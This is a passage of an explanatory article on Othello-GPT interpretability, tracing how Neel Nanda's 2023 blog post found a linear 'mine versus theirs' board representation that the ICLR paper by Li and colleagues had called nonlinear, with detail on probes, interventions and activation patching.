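# Linear board-state probes in Othello-GPT: how a 2023 blog post corrected a peer-reviewed claim

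## Othello, transformers and probes

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it only on lists of moves, then found that they could recover the state of the board from the numbers inside it. Only a nonlinear method worked for them, so they concluded in the paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023, that the network represents the board nonlinearly. In March 2023, Neel Nanda reported in a blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, that a linear method also works if each disc is labelled as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The disagreement matters beyond Othello because many attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks assume that networks represent information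 linearly.

### The game

Othello is played by two players, Black and White, on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with four discs in the centre, black on d5 and e4 and white on d4 and e5. Here letters mark columns from the left and numbers mark rows from the top; Li and colleagues letter the rows instead, so their square names differ. Black moves first. On each move, a player places a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of enemy discs lies between it and another of the player's discs. The player then flips every enemy disc enclosed this way.

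The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* call this outflanking. A move must outflank at least one disc, and a player with no such move passes. The player must flip every outflanked disc. Only runs that start at the newly placed disc count, so flipped discs never cause further flips. The game ends when neither side can move, and the colour with more discs wins. Winning doesn't matter in what follows, because the standard version of Othello-GPT learned from random legal games.

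Suppose Black opens at f5. The white disc on e5 now lies between black discs on d5 and f5, and Black turns it over. White answers at f6. On the diagonal d4, e5, f6 the disc on e5 is now a black disc between two white ones, so it goes back to white. Here are the first six moves of one legal game:

| Move | Player | Square | Discs turned over | e5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | f5 | e5 | black |
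| 2 | White | f6 | e5 | white |
| 3 | Black | e6 | e5 | black |
| 4 | White | f4 | e4, f5 | black |
| 5 | Black | e3 | e4 | black |
| 6 | White | c5 | d5, e5 | white |

In Othello, a move can change the colour of discs on other squares. In one game, the disc on e5 changed colour four times in six moves, although neither player had played on e5. The last change was caused by a move two squares away. Along a full row, a move can flip a disc six squares away.

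Move 6 also depended on earlier moves. White's disc on c5 captured e5 only because move 4 had made f5 white. Had f5 still been black, c5 would have left the whole row unchanged. A linear function of the move list would add up a fixed contribution from each move to the colour of e5, but the effect of c5 on e5 varies from game to game. Occupancy is much easier to compute because a move fills its square permanently. Li and colleagues point out that occupancy is a linear function of the moves, while the full board state generally is not. Nanda considers an Othello board much harder to compute than a chess position because moves can flip distant discs.

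### The network

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but its input is games instead of sentences. Each move is one token, or word in the model's vocabulary. Li and colleagues count 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are full from the start. Nanda counts 61 because he includes a token for a pass. The model receives the game above as f5, f6, e6, f4, e3, c5. The tokens don't identify the player, but a move's position in the list does if nobody has passed. Nothing in the input shows that f5 and f6 are neighbours.

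The model turns each token into a vector of 512 numbers. This is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that exists at every position in the move list and that each of the model's eight layers reads from and adds to. In the notation of Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, lightly simplified, a layer does its work in two steps:

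x_mid = x + Σ Att_h(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The Att_h are eight attention heads, which copy information into the current position from the residual streams at earlier positions, never from later ones. The MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. Both change the residual stream only by adding to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have written so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) based its method for analysing transformers on this fact.

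After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for each possible next move. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training adjusts all the weights so that the move that actually came next gets a higher probability. In random games any legal move may come next, so the best a model can do is spread all its probability over the legal moves.

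A programmer with this task would keep a board in memory and update it after each move, but a transformer has no such loop. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board one move at a time would take as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight. If it computes the board at all, it has to do so within those eight layers, at every position in the move list in parallel.

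### Reading the board with a probe

None of the 512 numbers has a label such as "colour of e5". To test whether they encode the colour anyway, researchers train a second, much smaller model called a probe. They freeze Othello-GPT, run games through it, and record the residual stream x at some layer after each move. A simple program supplies the true state of every square. The probe learns to predict that state from x, and the researchers measure its accuracy on examples held back from training.

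A linear probe has the form

p(x) = softmax(Wx).

For one square, W holds three rows of 512 weights, one row each for black, white and empty. Multiplying a row by x gives a single weighted sum, which measures how far x points in the direction that the row defines. The largest of the three sums gives the answer. The nonlinear probe in the Othello work has a layer in between:

p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)).

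Here W₂ produces a set of intermediate sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ combines the results. This addition makes the probe much more capable. For example, if the network stores a signed number z along some direction, a nonlinear probe can compute its absolute value as ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) and so detect whether z is far from zero on either side. A single weighted sum of z cannot do this, because it only rises or only falls as z grows.

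Probing was an established technique by the time Li and colleagues used it. Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), traces it to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical properties from word vectors. Probing is attractive because the inside of a network is opaque, and a probe gives a definite number for a definite property. Interpreting that number is harder, and two difficulties recur.

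One problem with probes is that the probe may compute the board itself. In Nanda's extreme example, a very powerful model used as the probe could extract the list of moves from the vector x and compute the board from scratch. The high accuracy would then come from the probe's own computation. Othello is especially vulnerable to this problem because the moves completely determine the board. Any vector that preserves the moves therefore contains the information needed to reconstruct the board, even if the network has computed nothing.

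Researchers can check a probe's results by also probing an untrained copy of the network. This usually gives better results than one would guess, because even random weights preserve some information about the input. Belinkov also describes a control by Hewitt and Liang, who shuffled the labels at random so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. They then subtracted the probe's accuracy on the shuffled task from its accuracy on the real one. The difference tended to be large for linear probes but not for nonlinear ones, so some of the nonlinear probes' accuracy may have come from memorising.

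A number of researchers have argued for simple probes, but a weak probe can miss information that is there. *DirectProbe* (2021) warns that linear classifiers may mischaracterise representations that need a curved boundary between classes, and Belinkov reports an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a network holds. Both positions have merit because the two kinds of probe measure different things. A powerful probe estimates what someone could work out from x, while a linear probe tests whether the network has already worked it out, except for one weighted sum. Success with a linear probe is therefore strong evidence about the network, but failure is weaker evidence because it concerns only the labels the researcher chose.

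The other difficulty is that a network may contain a property without using it. The probe and the network are trained separately, and a probe's accuracy is not evidence of how the network makes its predictions. Belinkov cites experiments he ran with Ravichander and Hovy in which probes recovered properties that were of no use for the network's own task. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

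### What an intervention settles

To test whether the model uses the information a probe reads, an experimenter can change the activations and observe the output. In the game above, after White's f6, Black's legal moves are c4, d3, e6 and f7. If e5 were black instead of white, e6 would no longer be legal, because it would outflank nothing, but c3 and g7, on the diagonal through e5, would become legal. The experimenter edits x until the probe's output for e5 switches from white to black, runs the remaining layers, and looks at the predicted moves. If the probability of e6 falls and the probabilities of c3 and g7 rise, the later layers use whatever the experimenter changed.

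Li and colleagues successfully ran interventions of this kind, and Nanda took them as very strong evidence that the probe had found something real. However, they don't establish whether the network or the probe computes the colour. If the network stores two simpler quantities, each along its own direction, and the nonlinear probe combines them into a colour, then editing x until the probe's output switches will alter at least one of those quantities. The later layers may then respond just as the rules require, which would show that the information matters but not how the network stores it. A successful edit through a nonlinear probe is therefore consistent with either a nonlinear representation or a linear representation of something else. An edit through a linear probe is less ambiguous because it can move x along one known direction.

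### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features, meaning properties of their input, as directions in activation space. An activation vector x is then approximately a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed direction for one feature and each a is the strength of that feature on the current input. Nanda and colleagues credit the idea to a 2013 paper by Tomáš Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig on word vectors, the lists of numbers by which language models represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as one would expect if gender were roughly a single direction that many words share.

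There is some reason to expect networks to represent features as directions. Every layer of a transformer begins by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, and one matrix multiplication can pick out any combination of such features. Nanda and colleagues offer this only as a partial explanation, and in 2023 they called the hypothesis controversial and said it lacked conclusive evidence.

For anyone who wants to reverse-engineer a network, a great deal depends on it. The residual stream is a sum, x = e + o₁ + o₂ + …, where e is the token vector and each o is the output of one attention head or MLP. If a feature lies along a direction w, its strength splits exactly:

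w·x = w·e + w·o₁ + w·o₂ + …

Researchers can then calculate how much each component contributed to, say, the score for "e5 is empty", and study how the largest contributor computed its share. They can't in general do this with a nonlinear probe, because a nonlinear function of a sum doesn't usually split into one term for each part. A linear probe also makes editing simpler, because adding a multiple of w to x changes the feature, while a nonlinear probe requires a search by gradient descent.

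Convenience for researchers is not evidence that the hypothesis is true. Nanda expected linear features, and he wrote that finding a nonlinear board representation in Othello-GPT would have made him notably more pessimistic about whether networks could be reverse-engineered at all.

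## The ICLR paper's case for a nonlinear board

### A precedent in chess

Othello-GPT had a forerunner in chess. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained transformers on lists of chess moves and tested whether the models kept track of the pieces. They wrote each move as the square a piece leaves followed by the square it reaches, so e2e4 becomes two tokens, e2 and e4. This notation allowed them to test the model through its ordinary input. For example, after the moves e2e4, e7e5, g1f3, b8c6, d2d4, h7h6, the experimenter adds the token f1, where White has a bishop, and checks which token the model considers most probable next. The bishop can reach e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. A prediction of g2 would suggest that the model had lost track of the pawn there, while g1 would suggest that it was not treating the piece on f1 as a bishop.

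After training on 200,000 games, the model predicted a legal square 97.7% of the time when the prompt was the piece that actually moved next, and 91.9% of the time for other movable pieces. The test positions were 51 to 100 moves into games absent from the training data. With only 15,000 training games, these figures fell to 74.0% and 65.5%. In a variant, Toshniwal and colleagues inserted the letter of the moving piece into some of the training moves. At test time they could then enter N, for knight, and check whether the model output a square that held a knight. With the largest training set, the output was correct every time for the kind of piece about to move, and 99.6% of the time for other kinds.

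They trained no probes, partly because a probe's complexity can affect the conclusions researchers draw from it, so their evidence is entirely behavioural. A model that answers such prompts correctly must have the positions of the pieces available in some form, but the answers don't reveal the form. Li and colleagues name this work as a major motivation for their own, and they set out to study the internal representation, which it had not examined.

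### Training on random games

The Othello experiment was part of a larger dispute about what language models learn from text. On one view, they memorise what Li and colleagues call "surface statistics", a long list of correlations with no model of the process that produced the text. Othello suits a test of this view because its rules are simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games to memorise.

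Li and colleagues trained separate networks on two collections of games. The championship set combined 7,605 games from one website and 132,921 from another, and they kept a fifth for validation. The synthetic set had 20 million training games and about 3.8 million validation games, all made of random legal moves. Both networks started from random weights.

*Emergent World Representations* tested how well each network had learned the rules by checking, at each move of the validation games, whether the network's most probable next move was legal. The network trained on synthetic games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the one trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. The test is fairly lenient, since a network only has to find one legal move in each position, but the gap between 93.29% and 0.01% shows that training taught the network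 a great deal about legality.

The result on championship games was probably worse because there was less training data. The synthetic training set was nearly 180 times as large. A January 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *Large language models learn to represent the world*, initially suggested that the network was too small to learn both legality and good strategy, but its author later withdrew this and attributed the difference mostly to the amount of data.

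Memorisation was the obvious alternative explanation for the 0.01% error rate. To test it, Li and colleagues generated another 20 million games without one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on these games still made an illegal top choice only 0.02% of the time on unseen test sequences. On the LessWrong post's reading, the test included games with all four openings. Even if every error had occurred in games with the missing opening, the error rate in those games would have been only about 0.08%.

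Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so some of the test boards may have appeared in training through other move sequences. Li and colleagues answer that recognising the board behind an unfamiliar sequence would still support their hypothesis. That seems right, because a network needs something like a board to treat two different move lists as the same position.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

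Li and colleagues next trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty from the activations after each layer. They trained the probes on four fifths of the examples and tested them on the rest. The table gives the percentage of tiles each probe got wrong.

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, championship | Linear, synthetic | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, championship | Nonlinear, synthetic |
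|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

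The linear probe never got below 20% error. Its lowest error on the synthetic network was 20.4%, at layer 3, compared with 27.6% at the same layer of an untrained network. Training the network therefore helped the linear probe only a little. The nonlinear probe's error on the synthetic network fell with each layer, reaching 1.7% at layer 7.

The linear probe's 20.4% error almost certainly reflects trouble with disc colour, since much of its score comes from empty tiles. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 52.95% of the time, so on average about 53% of the tiles hold a disc. (A footnote in the paper gives 47% for the same error rate, but that looks like the accuracy.) A probe that separated empty from occupied tiles perfectly but guessed each disc's colour at random would be wrong on about 26.5% of tiles, close to the linear probe's error on an untrained network. By the same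 arithmetic, a probe with a 20.4% error and no mistakes about occupancy would get only about 61% of the colours right, while the nonlinear probe at layer 7 would get about 97% right.

The untrained network also serves as a control on the nonlinear probe. If the probe had been computing the board itself from traces of the moves, it should have done reasonably well on the untrained network too, but it got 25.4% wrong at best, hardly better than the linear probe. The control isn't conclusive, since training might have put the moves into a more convenient form without computing the board. Still, the probe would then have to apply most of Othello's flipping rule with one hidden layer, and the steady fall in error over seven layers looks more like a computation inside Othello-GPT.

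Li and colleagues also grouped the nonlinear probes' results by how long each tile had been in its current state. The probes were most accurate on tiles that had changed some time ago, and less accurate on tiles that had changed recently or very long ago. The researchers also projected each tile's vector of probe weights into a space they could plot. When they joined neighbouring tiles, the result looked somewhat like an Othello board. The untrained network gave a jumbled version of the same grid, so the picture is weak evidence at most.

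### A hundred random seeds

Training a probe involves chance, for instance in its starting weights, so a difference between two probes could come from an unlucky run. Li and colleagues repeated the measurements with 100 random seeds and reported the standard deviation of every error rate in the table, none above 0.10 percentage points. At layer 7 of the synthetic network, the error rates of the linear and nonlinear probes differ by 20.5 points, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.05.

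This rules out luck as an explanation of the gap. A linear probe trained to separate black, white and empty does fail on these activations, and anyone who repeats the measurement should expect the same result. But every run used the same three labels. If the labels cause the failure, every run will fail in the same way and the standard deviation will still be small, so repeating the experiment can't reveal that the labels were the wrong choice.

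### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues intervened on the activations. The procedure goes as follows.

1. Run a partial game through the network up to a chosen layer, L_s, and take the activation vector x at the last move. The probe reads a board B from it.
2. Choose one tile and define a target board B′ that differs from B only there.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss L between the probe's output and B′, which is small when the probe gives B′ a high probability. Leave the probe's weights fixed and change x to reduce the loss:

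   x′ ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here α is the step size. The procedure repeats the step to push the probe's reading towards B′. It then passes the edited vector to the next layer and edits that layer's output in the same way, continuing to the last layer. Finally, the predicted moves are compared with the legal moves on B′.

The formula is ordinary gradient descent, except that it updates the activations and keeps the probe's weights fixed, the reverse of what happens in training. The intervention needs the gradient because a nonlinear probe has no single direction for "black on e5", so the best direction to push x depends on the current value of x.

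Step 4 is necessary because the edit changes only the last position in the move list, and attention in later layers still copies information from the earlier, unedited positions. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped a disc at layer 5, but the probe at layer 6 read the original colour again. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the original colour no longer came back.

The choice of L_s involves a trade-off. In the shallow layers, the board representation isn't yet reliable enough to edit. In the deepest layers, the edit changes the probe's reading, but too few layers remain to turn the new board into new moves. Editing five layers, starting at layer 4, worked best.

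To score the edits, Li and colleagues built two sets of 1,000 cases. Each case consisted of a partial game, a tile and a new state for that tile. The "natural" set contained positions that legal play can reach, while the "unnatural" set contained positions that it can't reach and that therefore could not have appeared in training. For a B′ with N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

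In the earlier example, after Black's f5 and White's f6, turning e5 black makes c3, c4, d3, f7 and g7 the legal moves, so N is 5. Suppose the edit failed and the top five predictions were still the old legal moves (c4, d3, e6 and f7) plus some irrelevant square. The error would be 4, because e6 and the irrelevant square are illegal and the legal moves c3 and g7 are missing.

| Set | Null intervention | After the edit |
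|---|---|---|
| Natural | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unnatural | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The null intervention is the baseline in which the experimenter changes nothing and scores the network's original predictions against B′. Because both lists have N entries, every wrong move among the predictions leaves out one right move, so any case with a mistake has an error of at least 2. The average error of 0.12 after intervention therefore means that at most 6% of the natural cases contained any mistake, and the average of 0.06 means that at most 3% of the unnatural ones did.

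The unnatural cases are stronger evidence than the natural ones. A network that had memorized typical positions and their legal moves would have nothing stored for a board that cannot occur, but Othello-GPT's predictions followed the rules on such boards almost perfectly. This suggests that the later layers apply something close to the general rule for legal moves to whatever the edit changed.

A single vector, x, encodes all 64 tiles, so pushing it towards a new colour for one tile could also disturb the others. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for changes to the other tiles, with nine different weights. When edits started at layer 5 on the natural set, the average error was 0.22 without the penalty and ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 with it, so the penalty brought no clear benefit.

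They also used the edits to study individual predictions, flipping one tile's state at a time in the activations and measuring how much the probability of the network's top move fell. They call the resulting pictures latent saliency maps. For the synthetic network, the tiles with the largest effect were nearly always those that made the move legal. For the championship network, many other tiles mattered as well, as one would expect if it had also learned something about good play. The method misses some causes because a move that captures discs along two lines stays legal when one of them is broken, so its probability need not fall.

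### "Nonlinear in an essential way"

Li and colleagues inferred from the probe results that if the network represents the board at all, the representation "does not have a simple linear form". They wrote in their conclusion that it "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way", wording that remains in the June 2024 revision. In the abstract, they also describe "an emergent nonlinear internal representation of the board state".

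The ICLR paper makes two claims, and the evidence for the first is much stronger. The legal-move rates, the nonlinear probes, the untrained control and the interventions all support the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation. The claim that the representation is nonlinear depends on the failure of the linear probe. The 100 seeds don't support this second claim, and neither do the interventions, since an edit through a nonlinear probe can succeed whether the underlying features are linear or not.

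Li and colleagues also took the weights of the linear probes as directions for the tiles and used them to estimate which tiles mattered for each predicted move. The results fitted the rules of Othello poorly. This did not settle whether linear directions represent the tiles, because the nonlinear probes gave similar results when used in the same way. Li and colleagues guessed that the fault lay in treating the network's predictions as locally linear in the activations, and not in the probe directions.

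The linear probe's failure shows that the representation is nonlinear only if a linear representation would have encoded each square as black, white or empty. The experiments didn't test this assumption, and Nanda and colleagues later showed it was wrong by probing for "my colour" and "opponent's colour" instead. It was a natural assumption because the rules of Othello are written in terms of black and white discs, and any program that plays the game could store them that way.

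In a footnote, Li and colleagues explain why they didn't probe for whether tiles were occupied. Occupancy is a linear function of the moves, so success would have shown little. They chose black, white and empty because these labels were a harder target, one that a network could not pass along from its input without real computation. The footnote doesn't discuss whether the network might divide up the discs differently.

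### How readers received it

ICLR 2023 accepted the paper for an oral presentation, which few accepted papers receive. Kenneth Li also explained the work to a wider audience in a blog post for *The Gradient*. The main finding appealed to readers because it was relevant to a popular debate over whether language models only manipulate symbols.

*Large language models learn to represent the world* shows how an interested outsider read the paper that January. Its author, who says they are not an expert in interpretability, accepts the linear probe result and infers that the network doesn't simply have "an 'E3 neuron' or whatever". The author's doubts are about whether Othello-GPT has a world model at all.

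In the post's version of the objection, the legal moves in most positions already reveal a good deal about the board, so any network that can work out the legal moves must contain information from which a probe can partly reconstruct the board. If the probes do just that, editing x until the probe outputs a new board may amount to editing the list of legal moves directly, which would explain why the network then predicts the new list. The post's author could not refute this and suggested checking whether the probes do better in positions where the legal moves come closer to determining the board. That test would be hard to interpret, because the network may simply work better early in the game.

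The untrained control doesn't answer this objection, since an untrained network can't find legal moves either. But some of Li and colleagues' other results count against it. The network computes its final move scores from the output of layer 8 with a single matrix multiplication, so the legal moves should be easiest to read there. If the probe were inferring the board from them, it should do best at that layer, but its error rises there from 1.7% to 4.6%. The intervention results also count against the objection. An edit that directly changed a list of legal moves should work well in the deepest layers, but those are the layers where the edit changes the probe's reading without changing the predictions to match.

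Legal moves alone also can't determine most of the board late in a game. With five empty squares left, there are at most 32 possible sets of legal moves, while 59 discs each have a colour. It's hard to see how a probe that relied on legal moves could average 1.7% error over whole games. The objection might explain part of the probe's accuracy early in a game, but not the whole result.

In a later review of the post, its author still considered the paper good evidence that even small transformers can build internal models, but admitted not having followed whether later work had refuted or extended it. In the original post, the author had questioned almost every step between the probes and the world model but, like Li and colleagues, had taken the division into black and white discs for granted.

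## The March 2023 post: finding "mine" and "theirs"

### Two explanations for one result

Nanda believed the results of the ICLR paper's interventions but distrusted its techniques. He thought anyone who really understood a network's internals should be able to read and edit them with something as simple as a linear probe, and that more powerful techniques make it easy to fool oneself. He also worried that gradient descent on the activations can push a network far from how it normally runs.

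He saw two possible explanations for why linear probes failed while the edits worked. The network might store the board nonlinearly and use it in that form, or it might store simpler features linearly, from which the nonlinear probe computed black and white. He leaned towards the second explanation, but he counted the successful edits as moderate evidence that the board was stored nonlinearly.

After finishing the work, Nanda learned that Chris Olah, a well-known interpretability researcher, and Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the ICLR paper, had already discussed this question and disagreed. According to Nanda, Olah had registered a prediction that the probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the representation itself was nonlinear. This second-hand account doesn't include either man's reasoning, but it suggests that the answer wasn't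 obvious beforehand, even to people who knew the subject well.

### One changed move

Nanda got his main results in about 20 hours over a weekend, as an experiment in doing research fast, then spent another month of spare time writing them up. He could start straight away because Kenneth Li had released the network's weights, the games and the code. He knew nothing about Othello, so he spent the first 30 to 60 minutes playing against a program. His one concrete idea was to figure out how a trained nonlinear probe worked, which would have tested the second explanation directly. That looked like too much trouble, so he began exploring the network instead.

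His main tool was activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs that differ in one detail, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Most of the network's computation is the same in both runs, so if copying an activation changes the output, that activation is probably related to the detail.

It is hard to find a principled pair of games to compare in Othello, because moves have to be legal and changing one in the middle of a game changes everything after it. Nanda gave up looking for such a pair. He took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and changed only the last, from H0 to G0. His labels letter the rows and number the columns from 0, so H0 is the bottom left corner and G0 is the square above it. The change made C0, further up the same edge, illegal for the next player, so the logit for C0 was high in the original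 run and low in the altered one. He scored each patch by how much of this difference it restored, from 0 for no change to 1 for full recovery.

Nanda first patched whole layers, which he also numbers from 0, so his layer 5 is the sixth of the eight. The MLPs in layers 0, 5 and 6 mattered a lot, the MLP in layer 4 and the attention in layer 7 mattered a little, and he could ignore the rest. He then calculated how much each neuron contributed directly to the C0 logit in each run. A neuron here is one of the 2,048 intermediate values in a layer's MLP. Only about ten of the network's roughly 16,000 neurons made much difference.

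Patching all 16,000 neurons would have been slow, so he tried those whose activations differed most between the runs. Copying the value of any one of these neurons from the altered run into the original run did little damage. But copying the original value of neuron 1393 in layer 5 into the altered run recovered 75% of the difference.

The neuron, which Nanda calls L5N1393, was thus nearly sufficient for the C0 prediction but not necessary for it. This didn't surprise Nanda, partly because the network was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step. Dropout encourages redundancy, so removing one neuron may have little effect on the prediction even if restoring it helps a lot.

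The neuron's effect was also much larger than its direct contribution to the C0 logit, so it worked partly through later layers. In layer 7, for example, a single neuron had strongly lowered the C0 logit in both runs, and the patch suppressed that neuron. Nanda guessed that this was another side effect of dropout. He did not pursue it further and turned to what L5N1393 itself responded to.

### What neuron 1393 detected

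He ran the network on 50 games, about 3,000 moves, and looked at the 30 moves where the neuron was most active. In some of these positions D1 was white and E2 was black, and in others the colors were reversed. The neuron tended to fire on every other move within a game, on odd moves in some games and even moves in others.

To see the pattern across all 30 positions, Nanda averaged the boards, scoring a black disc as 1, a white disc as −1 and an empty square as 0. He then averaged them again after multiplying the board by −1 on every other move, which made a disc of the player to move always score 1.

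| Player to move | D1 | E2 | Ordinary scores (D1, E2) | Flipped scores (D1, E2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | white | black | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| White | black | white | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Average | | | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

The ordinary scores cancelled out, so the neuron appeared unrelated to the colour of either square. With the flipped scores, the average over the 30 positions reached the maximum on both squares, because D1 always held a disc of the opponent's and E2 always held one of the player to move.

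This pattern is sensible to detect in Othello because C0, D1 and E2 are consecutive squares on a diagonal. A player with a disc on E2 and an enemy disc on D1 may play on C0 if it is empty. The geometry probably also explains the patching experiment. G0 is on the other diagonal through E2, so a disc played there could have flipped the E2 disc that made C0 a legal move.

A few other neurons also gave clean averages only on the flipped boards. Nanda had already seen a clue but not recognised it. Some attention heads attended only to moves of the same parity as the current one, which in a game without passes are all made by one player. He first thought of the two labels as "next player" and "previous player", and later adopted the simpler "my colour" and "their colour" thanks to Olah.

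He now had a possible explanation for the failure of the original linear probes. "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based", he wrote in his log. He thought the network might not track black and white as such, so that a probe trained across successive moves would have to be nonlinear to work. His instinct was to check many more neurons first, but he was late for work and wanted to move fast, so he went straight to training a linear probe.

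Nanda later compared the neuron's activations on positions with and without the pattern of an empty C0, an enemy disc on D1 and a friendly disc on E2. Almost all the high activations came from positions with the pattern, but many positions with the pattern gave negative activations. He concluded that the pattern was necessary but not sufficient, and that the neuron might respond to a more specific version of it. The neuron also slightly raised the logit for D1, which makes no sense if D1 is already occupied. It was still useful to the research, since it only had to suggest a hypothesis that he could test on the whole board.

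### Probes for one player at a time

Nanda had never trained a probe before, and he made most of his choices for convenience. He kept the labels black, white and empty, and trained separate linear probes for odd moves, when Black plays, and even moves, when White plays. The more obvious test was to relabel every disc as "mine" or "theirs" and train one probe on all moves, but he expected that to be a pain to code. Black discs are always "mine" on odd moves and "theirs" on even moves, so within each set the color labels group the discs the same way "mine" and "theirs" would.

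He trained the probes on four million random games, using the residual stream after layer 6 because that seemed late enough to be safe. He left out the first and last five moves of each game, where the network behaved strangely. On the first move, for instance, the residual stream's norm was about 20 times as large as on any other.

The post describes these probes as nearly perfectly accurate. Nanda tested them on 100 games, about 5,000 positions, again leaving out the opening and closing moves. The linear probe in the ICLR paper misclassified 22.2% of tiles at the same depth in the network.

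The missing moves make the comparison slightly unfair, but they can't account for a gap this large. They are 10 of the 59 positions in a game, or about 17%. If the original probe had covered all 59 positions equally and got every tile wrong in those ten, its error on the other 49 would still have been about 6%. Its real error on those 49 must have been much higher, because few tiles hold discs early in a game and a linear probe can easily recognise empty tiles.

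High accuracy on one player's moves doesn't by itself show that the network uses relative colour, because "mine" always means the same colour on those moves. The transfer between the probes is better evidence. Nanda took the probe he had trained with Black to play, swapped its outputs for black and white, and applied it to positions with White to play. It worked fairly well without further training, though less well on the corners. The reverse transfer worked too. If the network had stored "black on e5" along one fixed direction, the probe should have transferred without the swap and failed with it.

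The weights of the two probes were consistent with this. For each square, Nanda subtracted the direction for white from the direction for black to get a direction that separates the two colours. The resulting directions from the two probes were nearly the negatives of each other. A direction that meant "black" on one move meant "white" on the next, so no stable direction for "black" existed for a linear probe trained on all moves together. Nanda speculated that the nonlinear probe had also read whose turn it was and combined the two features.

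He had trained the probes only on layer 6, but they also worked very well on the residual stream after layer 4 without retraining. They did less well at layers 3 and 7. This fits a model that has computed the full board by the end of layer 4, the fifth of its eight layers, and keeps it readable while later layers use it. He later wrote that he should have trained at the layer where the board is first complete. The post mistakenly gives this as layer 6 instead of layer 4, as a reader pointed out in the comments.

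### What a linear direction makes possible

For the rest of the work, Nanda reduced the three directions per square to two. With Black to play, they are

w_mine = w_black − w_white

w_blank = w_empty − ½(w_black + w_white)

The first direction separates the player's own discs from the opponent's, and the second separates empty squares from occupied ones. Two directions are enough because softmax depends only on the differences between the three scores. He scaled both to length 1. He called the choice of w_blank not very principled, but it seemed to work.

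Because each square had a linear direction, Nanda could split its "mine" score into contributions from each layer. In one example, the MLPs contributed almost nothing for most squares but strongly affected a stripe of discs that the opponent had just captured. He suggested that the MLPs might calculate which discs a move captures and that attention might then collect the results from earlier moves, but one position is weak evidence for this.

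He also compared a neuron's input weights with the new directions. For L5N1393, the comparison indicated an empty C0, an enemy disc on D1 and a friendly disc on E2. This was much the same description he had reached earlier from the positions that activated the neuron. The two methods aren't fully independent, since both rely on his choice of flipped colours, but they could easily have identified different squares. By his estimate, the probe directions accounted for 64% of the neuron's input, so a good part of that input may be something else.

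He had more trouble with the "empty" direction. He thought he had found a set of layer 4 neurons that each computed whether a particular square was empty. This was odd, because a single attention layer can probably compute occupancy. He then noticed that the neurons' outputs were an even better match for the directions the network uses at the end to score each move. A high score for a square implies that the square is empty. By layer 6 the network is already computing those scores, so the probe had probably learned to use them as a shortcut.

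This is a general danger for probes, including linear ones. A probe is trained to find whatever predicts its label, so the direction it finds for "empty" may not be the one the network uses. The danger is smaller for "mine" and "theirs", because the legal moves give much less information about who owns each disc. Testing whether the network uses these directions still required editing its activations.

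### Editing by one coordinate

To flip a disc, Nanda took the residual stream x after layer 4 and calculated its coordinate along the "mine" direction for that square, w·x. He replaced the coordinate with −s times its old value and left everything else in x alone:

x′ = x − (1 + s)(w·x)w

Here w has length 1 and s is a scale he set by hand, between 0 and 16. With s = 1, the edit reverses the sign of the coordinate, so the player's own disc becomes the opponent's or vice versa. With s = 0, it erases the coordinate.

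Nanda changed one coordinate at one layer and let the network finish running, whereas Li and colleagues had needed repeated gradient steps at several layers. In his first attempt he used s = 1, and the predicted moves changed roughly as the altered board required.

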